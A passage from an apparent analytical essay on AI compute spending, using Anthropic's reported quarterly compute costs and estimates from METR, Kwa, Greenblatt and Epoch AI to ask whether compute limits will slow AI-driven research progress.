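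Anthropic's spending makes the footnote doubtful. In the second quarter, it spent 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue on compute, or about $5.6 billion. Subtracting that from the $8.9 billion spent in the first half leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. Compute spending went from $3.3 billion to $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, tripling in six months, whereas the longer trend was a 4-fold rise in a year. Some of the increase went to serving more customers, and some to the higher prices of short-term contracts. The public figures don't show whether experiment compute itself grew faster than before, though Anthropic and perhaps METR know.

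Compute growing at the old rate would still be very different from a fixed supply. Kwa estimates that compute grows about 3-fold a year, which with Greenblatt's exponent multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or 1.6, every year. A hardware freeze would end that increase and stop training runs from growing. In Greenblatt's split, the halt in training-run growth would immediately reduce overall progress from 2 times the old rate to about 1.7. After that, AI labour alone would have to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the AI researchers would have to share chips with the experiments.

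METR's finding of no bottleneck in the next twelve months therefore applies to a company that expects to keep buying compute, which is why Tadepalli accepts it. The finding may not hold for much longer than those twelve months. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers have been able to expand faster than the world's total supply of AI compute because others still own most of it. Within a few years the leading developers may own a much larger share, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world can make chips.
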